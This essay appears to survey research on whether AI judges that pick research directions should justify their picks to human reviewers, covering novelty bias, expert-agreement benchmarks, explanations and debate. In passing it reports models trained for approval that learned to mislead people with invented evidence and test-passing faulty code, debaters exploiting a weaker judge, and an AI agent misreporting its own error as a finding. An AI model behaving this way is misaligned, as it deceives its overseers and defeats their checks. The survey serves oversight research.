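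Most of the agents' methods were standard. On sycophancy, 98% followed the approach of one well-known paper, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. A language model scored the winning methods for novelty, giving them 39 out of 100 on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. Requiring agents to explain methods like these would probably forfeit little of what outcome training gains.

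Chen and colleagues required something similar. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper that gave its motivation, described the method and cited at least five earlier works. Another model checked that the paper matched the code, but didn't judge whether the argument was convincing. The study had no comparison group that skipped the papers, so it can't show whether writing them made the agents favor methods with plenty of literature to cite.

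In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that a language model rated sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So some good unusual methods were available, but the agents found them only after the researchers ruled out the familiar ones.

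#### What the labels reward

A judge can learn to favor unusual work only if unusual work does well in its training records. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied research articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the 1% most cited in the long run. But they were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

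This is a problem for both of the usual training labels, journal prestige and citations. Gong and colleagues trained their models on journal prestige, so the models would learn to underrate some of the best novel work. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citations, and recent papers have had little time to collect any. Waiting longer would help, but a judge trained only on papers old enough to have a settled reputation will learn less about current methods. Citations don't always work against novelty, since Zhuang and Acuna found that more novel grants led to more citations.

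Benchmark results avoid the delay and don't depend on what other researchers think. Wen, Si and colleagues' system learned from such results, which may be why it leaned toward novelty. The type of label probably matters more than whether a judge learned from outcomes.

### How reviewers treat novel work

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues describe a large experiment in a real grant competition at a leading American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who each reviewed 15. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that novelty affects how reviewers judge proposals.

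Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result is convincing because reviewers were assigned at random, so the same proposal went to some who worked near its subject and others who didn't. The first is harder to interpret because novelty can't be assigned at random, and the most novel proposals may have been worse.

Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite pattern at journals in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), which covered 20,538 manuscripts sent to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. A manuscript counted as novel if its most unusual combinations of cited journals were rare, even if its typical combinations were common. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts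 even when the reviewers' recommendations were the same.

The two results can both be right, for several reasons:

- Journal reviewers can see the results. Grant reviewers have only a prediction, and a strange idea is easier to accept once it has worked.
- Authors choose what to submit. An unusual project that failed may never become a manuscript, so the novel work that reaches a journal is probably better than the novel work that people propose.
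- The measures differ. A paper that uses a physics technique on a biological question may cite an unusual mix of journals while testing a safe hypothesis.
- Boudreau and colleagues found the penalty for highly novel proposals, and the top fifth of journal manuscripts may include many that are only moderately novel.

A laboratory that reviews research directions before the work starts is in much the same position as the grant reviewers, so it should expect some penalty for novelty. The penalty might be larger if the reviewers are specialists in each subject. Journals also favor familiar work. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that the most conventional fifth of manuscripts were 16.3 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least conventional fifth. A justification that ties a new idea closely to existing work may do better than one that stresses its novelty.

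Neither study shows that reviewers rejected good ideas. To know that, someone would have had to carry out the proposals with low scores.

#### Noise or hostility

Reviewers often disagree with one another, which limits the harm a veto can do. In Wen, Si and colleagues' test, each expert agreed with the majority of their five-person panel 75% of the time. That is only six points above the 69% expected if all five had voted at random, because the majority includes the expert's own vote.

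If reviewers reject half of 1,000 normally distributed directions at random, the laboratory loses only about 6% of its pick's expected value. The loss grows if reviewers tend to dislike what the judge likes. Suppose they still pass half of all directions, their objections are unrelated to a direction's value, and their scores have a correlation of −0.2 with the judge's. The judge's top pick then passes only about a quarter of the time, and the loss roughly doubles. At a correlation of −0.5, the loss is more than a quarter of the pick's expected value.

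A laboratory therefore learns more from the correlation between the trained judge's scores and the review panel's scores than from a low approval rate or an average penalty for novelty. Any laboratory with both a judge and a panel could calculate this correlation in an afternoon, without running any experiments.

### A benchmark made from agreement

Developers may instead test a judge by comparing it with experts. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark does this for AI safety, where many questions have no measurable right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built it in these steps:

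1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often a proposal could appear.

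This left 92 pairs. Researchers who hadn't taken part in the relevant discussions chose the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most models scored close to chance.

The filtering was necessary because the researchers' first opinions agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and a benchmark should remove that noise. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they disagreed about how much importance, novelty and practicality mattered. Unusual ideas are likely to cause the last two kinds of disagreement, so the filters probably remove many of the cases where an outcome-trained judge could help.

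TASTE also can't show that a judge is better than the researchers. Suppose the researchers' preferred proposal is the better one in 70% of the pairs. A judge that was always right would score 70%, below the 77% for people, while a judge that copied the researchers' mistakes could score 100%. Fable 5's 60% could mean that it has poor judgment, or that it is sometimes right when the researchers are wrong.

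The first explanation is more likely for Fable 5. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, though they were instructed not to. Still, nobody knows how good the labels are, because nobody carried out the proposals. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion.

Baig and colleagues present TASTE as a way to measure progress on work that is hard to verify. Agreement with experts may be the best measure available for such work, and it would catch a model that prefers nonsense. But a developer who kept whichever model scored highest would be selecting for agreement with ten researchers, and could discard a model with the rare good judgment that outcome training is meant to produce.

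### Running what the reviewers rejected

The missing evidence is what happens to directions that a trained judge ranks highly and reviewers reject. None of the main studies has all of it:

| Study | Outcome-trained judge's choice | Reviewers' opinion beforehand | Results for ideas that reviewers disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | No | General expectations only | Yes |
| Wen, Si and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for 45 pairs | Yes, but only for published ideas |
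| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | No | No, only of finished work | No |
| Baig and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

The 33 unpublished ideas in Wen, Si and colleagues' test come closest to filling the gap. They came from a project by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which researchers rated AI and human ideas without knowing who had written them. Other researchers then carried out some of the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Comparing the early ratings with the system's predictions would show whether it picked any ideas that reviewers had rated poorly but that later worked. With only 33 ideas in the test, there might be just two or three such ideas.

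Si and colleagues' follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), found that ratings of the AI's ideas fell more than ratings of the human ideas after people had tried them. The reviewers had been too generous to the AI's ideas, whereas critics of the explanation requirement worry that reviewers will be too harsh.

Chen and colleagues' agents have produced a much larger collection of 1,601 short papers, each fixed before anyone saw the results. Nearly all the methods then received a score. Somebody could hide the scores, ask reviewers which methods they would have funded, and have a separately trained judge rank the same papers. If three reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of 240 papers, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the reviews would cost $36,000. The main weakness is that many of the methods are alike, so the sample should include as many as possible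 from the runs that required novelty.

A new experiment could look for unusual ideas deliberately. A laboratory would have reviewers and the judge assess every direction separately, then run a random selection from each of these groups:

- ranked high by the judge and accepted by reviewers
- ranked high by the judge and rejected by reviewers
- ranked low by the judge and rejected by reviewers

The last group is needed because rejected ideas might do well regardless of how the judge rated them. The reviewers would then be too strict, but the judge's picks would be no better than the other rejected ideas. If 30% of the rejected directions that the judge rated highly succeeded, compared with 15% of the others, the laboratory would need about 120 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 103 hours each, those 240 projects would take about 12 person-years of full-time work.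 Agents could do the work much faster on problems with short experiments.

The agents' mistakes could hide a good idea, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a finding about the models. A person would need to check a sample of the failures for errors like this one and a sample of the successes for cheating. The people who check or score the work should not know which group a project belongs to.

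Even 120 rejected directions might be too few if most of the value comes from rare discoveries. If one in a hundred such directions would lead to something important, a sample of 120 has a 30% chance of containing none. The laboratory would then see mostly ordinary failures and conclude that its reviewers had been right.

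## Does a written justification help people turn down bad directions?

Reviewers improve a laboratory's choices only if they accept a larger share of good directions than of bad ones. If they accept a fraction *a* of the good directions and a fraction *b* of the bad ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a direction is good by *a*/*b*. A justification is useful if reading it raises *a*/*b*.

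Testing this on real research is expensive, because somebody has to carry out the ideas to find out which ones were bad.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated on paper. A language model had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19, all about ways of prompting language models. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher wrote a short paper on the results, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews without knowing whether an idea came from a person or an AI. These were the average scores out of 10:

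| | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after the work | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas went from leading on all four measures beforehand to trailing on all four afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger drop was statistically significant on each measure. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, about one standard deviation of the individual reviews. A laboratory that relied on the initial ratings would have preferred the AI ideas without getting better results.

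Within each group, the ratings given before the work were also poor predictors of the later ones. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and the later scores are also opinions, so noise in them could hide part of a real relationship.

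The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. When reviewers had only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Once the research was done, they discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, poor choices of metric and heavy compute requirements, some of which a careful reader could have found in the proposal.

All the reviewers who rated ideas on paper saw a full proposal, so the experiment can't show how much the full text helped them. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports a test of this in a Dutch Research Council competition for €800,000 early-career grants. The council recruited 41 extra reviewers, whose scores didn't affect the 182 applications. About half of them read each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the rest read the CV and a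 one-paragraph summary.

Regular panel members ranked pairs of applications the same way as the extra reviewers 58.9% of the time when those reviewers had the full proposals and 55.2% when they had only summaries. The difference could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It also measured only how often reviewers agreed, which doesn't show whether they chose well.

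Even when both reviewers had read the proposals, they agreed on which proposed research was better only 53.4% of the time. Such low agreement limits how accurate they can be. If two equally good reviewers make independent errors and each is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 53.4% agreement means each is right about 63% of the time. Their accuracy is lower if some of the agreement comes from shared prejudices.

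Reviewers may have based many of these rankings on CVs. CVs wouldn't help a laboratory tell proposals apart if they all came from the same judge, so its reviewers might learn more from the text.

### Explanations that persuade

Most experiments on explanations use questions with known answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes earlier studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether or not the predictions were right. It examines when people use an explanation to check a prediction instead of relying on it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compares explanations with source passages and tests explanations that argue both for and against a claim.

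In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Twenty-five people saw each kind of explanation, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
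| The answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and cases for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That is a little harsh, because explanations arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4. But they didn't help people turn down wrong answers. Explanations arguing both for and against the answer did seem to help. Acceptance of wrong answers dropped by 7 points, although that could be luck with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition.

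Suppose one research direction in five is good and reviewers accept directions at these rates. If they saw only the judge's pick, 22% of the directions they approved would be good. Reading a case for the pick would raise this to 24%, and reading cases on both sides would raise it to 27%. Even with these explanations, the reviewers would reject between a quarter and a third of the good directions.

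Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time.

- When the AI was right, 89.2% of people's answers agreed with it if they saw its explanation, compared with 62.5% if they saw only its prediction.
- When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it.

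LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument, which may be why the explanations worked. Research proposals depend on facts that aren't on the page. Even in this experiment, people failed to correct the AI's mistakes more than half the time.

#### Evidence without the argument

The most useful comparison for a laboratory is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers asked people to check factual sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work and focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

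Where the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than people who worked alone (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and they were no less accurate where the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, so their gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

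*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that AI explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, while relevant passages from the source made them rely less, sometimes too little. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together because they don't let people verify the answer. A quotation with a link lets people verify it, at least in part.

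But when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who had become better at fact-checking, the quoted evidence no longer helped. The version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. Experienced research reviewers might likewise gain little from a written case and still be misled by it.

### Models that learn to win approval

Another problem is that a judge rewarded for acceptable justifications can learn what its reviewers find convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

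Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, that share rose by 18 points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The separate model that gave the rewards never received the stories. When the researchers repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance.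 They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the models in the other two experiments.

So the original study is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is still relevant to research review. Its model had no way to determine the right answer, and the source of its rewards couldn't check its answers, so training favoured ones that sounded good. Reviewers can't check whether a research direction will succeed, either. When the full story was available, training for approval made the answers more accurate. This suggests that rewarding a judge for its justifications is safer when the reward covers only claims reviewers can verify. Otherwise, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns, the errors that remain will mostly be ones reviewers miss.

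### An opponent for the proposal

The main remedy is to include arguments against the proposal. A critic model can list the proposal's faults, or two equally capable models can debate it. In a debate, each model defends one answer and attacks the other's arguments over several rounds, and then a less capable judge decides. This is meant to help the judge recognise flaws it couldn't find alone, because an opponent points them out.

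In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies. They arranged the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single advocate defended either the true or the false statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

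This is good evidence that a debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that a debate beats a single advocate, because the final gap was 9 points between groups of about 90 and 80 people. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on confident votes, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Reading the debates helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A laboratory therefore can't assume that debates will still help if it replaces its human reviewers with a weaker model.

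Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which people saw two complete fact-checks that reached opposite verdicts. People did about as well as they had without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The second fact-check seems to have prevented over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit of the first.

#### Training models to debate

Developers can also use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

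One danger is that a dishonest debater hides an error in a part of the argument that nobody can afford to check. Prover–estimator debate is a version of the game designed to prevent this:

1. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. Another model, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the claim where the estimator's probability looks most mistaken and breaks that claim down in turn.
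4. Once a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

The prover earns reward by exposing bad estimates. The estimator loses (y − p)² on each claim, where p is the probability it assigns to the claim being true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In theory, an honest prover gains and a dishonest one loses if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the claims can be cleanly divided into smaller ones.

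In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play this game with questions about long stories, but the models didn't learn it. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

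Guan and Hou argue that the game's incentives don't translate into something ordinary training can learn, but they don't think this refutes the method. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, the debates were short, and they never tested whether a prover could hide an error. The failure shows that a sound incentive isn't enough by itself, but it is little evidence about whether much stronger models could learn the game.

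#### Debating the future

Research proposals are harder to debate than facts. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters may know no more than the reviewers about whether an untested idea will work. An outcome-trained judge might predict better than either, but it can't contribute what it knows to a debate unless it can put it into words.

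An opponent can also object to any unusual direction on the grounds that nobody has shown it will work, which is true of good and bad directions alike. Jain and colleagues note that in earlier studies, arguments on both sides reduced over-reliance but made people distrust correct answers more often. A critic would probably be more useful if the laboratory asked it to find specific faults that reviewers could confirm.

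### What reviewers can check in advance

Several parts of a proposal don't depend on a forecast of its success:

| Part of the proposal | What reviewers can check before the work starts |
|---|---|
| Cost | Whether the budget covers the staff, computing and participants the plan needs |
| Prior work | Whether the cited results exist, and whether anyone has already tried the idea |
| Materials | Whether the datasets exist and contain the necessary information |
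| Predicted result | Whether the proposal names a measurement, a number and a method to beat |
| Stopping rule | Whether it names an early result that would end the project |

Someone can make these checks without the judge explaining its choice, and another model or a staff member could write most of the plan.

Si and colleagues found faults of this kind. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another named two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. The researchers also replaced evaluations by people with automatic scoring in six AI proposals, but in no human ones, mainly to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of the replaced evaluations, which involved native speakers of several languages, as a possible major contribution.

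The reviewers had all read these proposals, but only the researchers carrying them out found the faults. A laboratory would therefore have to assign somebody to look up the datasets and price the experiments.

Such checks wouldn't have prevented most of the disappointing results. When Si and colleagues left out the six ideas whose evaluations had changed, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Many proposals were feasible but produced weak results.

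#### Dropping the rest of the case

A rule requiring only the checkable parts would let those weak proposals through. Whether requiring a full explanation would do better depends on how well reviewers can predict success. Suppose a judge proposes 100 directions. Twenty have a fatal fault that a check could reveal, and 20 of the other 80 would succeed. The checks reject 15 of the faulty directions and no others.

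| Review | Projects funded | Successes | Projects per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Checkable parts only | 85 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Checks, then reviewers approve half at random | About 43 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Checks, then reviewers approve 60% of the good directions and 40% of the rest | 38 | 12 | 3.2 |

If the reviewers' forecasts are no better than chance, requiring a convincing case halves the number of successes without lowering the cost of each one. The reviewers in the last row are assumed to be slightly more skilled than people were in the best condition of Palod and colleagues' experiment. They lower the cost of each success, but they also reject 8 of the 20 good directions. A laboratory that couldn't afford 85 projects might do better to fund the ones its judge ranked highest.

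A stopping rule could save more than the reviewers' forecasts do. Suppose each project has a budget of 30 units and nine out of ten fail. If the rule stops two-thirds of the failing projects after a fifth of their budget, and stops none of the good ones, the average project uses about 16 units. The laboratory can then try nearly twice as many projects with the same total budget.

Predicted results become useful later, when the laboratory can compare them with what happened. If the judge gives a probability of success for each project, the laboratory can score those forecasts with the same squared penalty that Guan and Hou's game applies to the estimator. Reviewers would gradually learn how far to trust the judge's unexplained picks.

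The laboratory shouldn't let the system that proposes a project set the project's target, since an easy target and a loose stopping rule would make almost any project look successful. Exploratory work may not have a sensible target, so the laboratory could instead set a spending limit and a date to review the results.

The hardest part to check is whether a measurement captures what the project is supposed to improve. When that is in doubt, the laboratory still needs a written argument for the measurement and someone to look for flaws in it, but it doesn't need an argument that the project will succeed.
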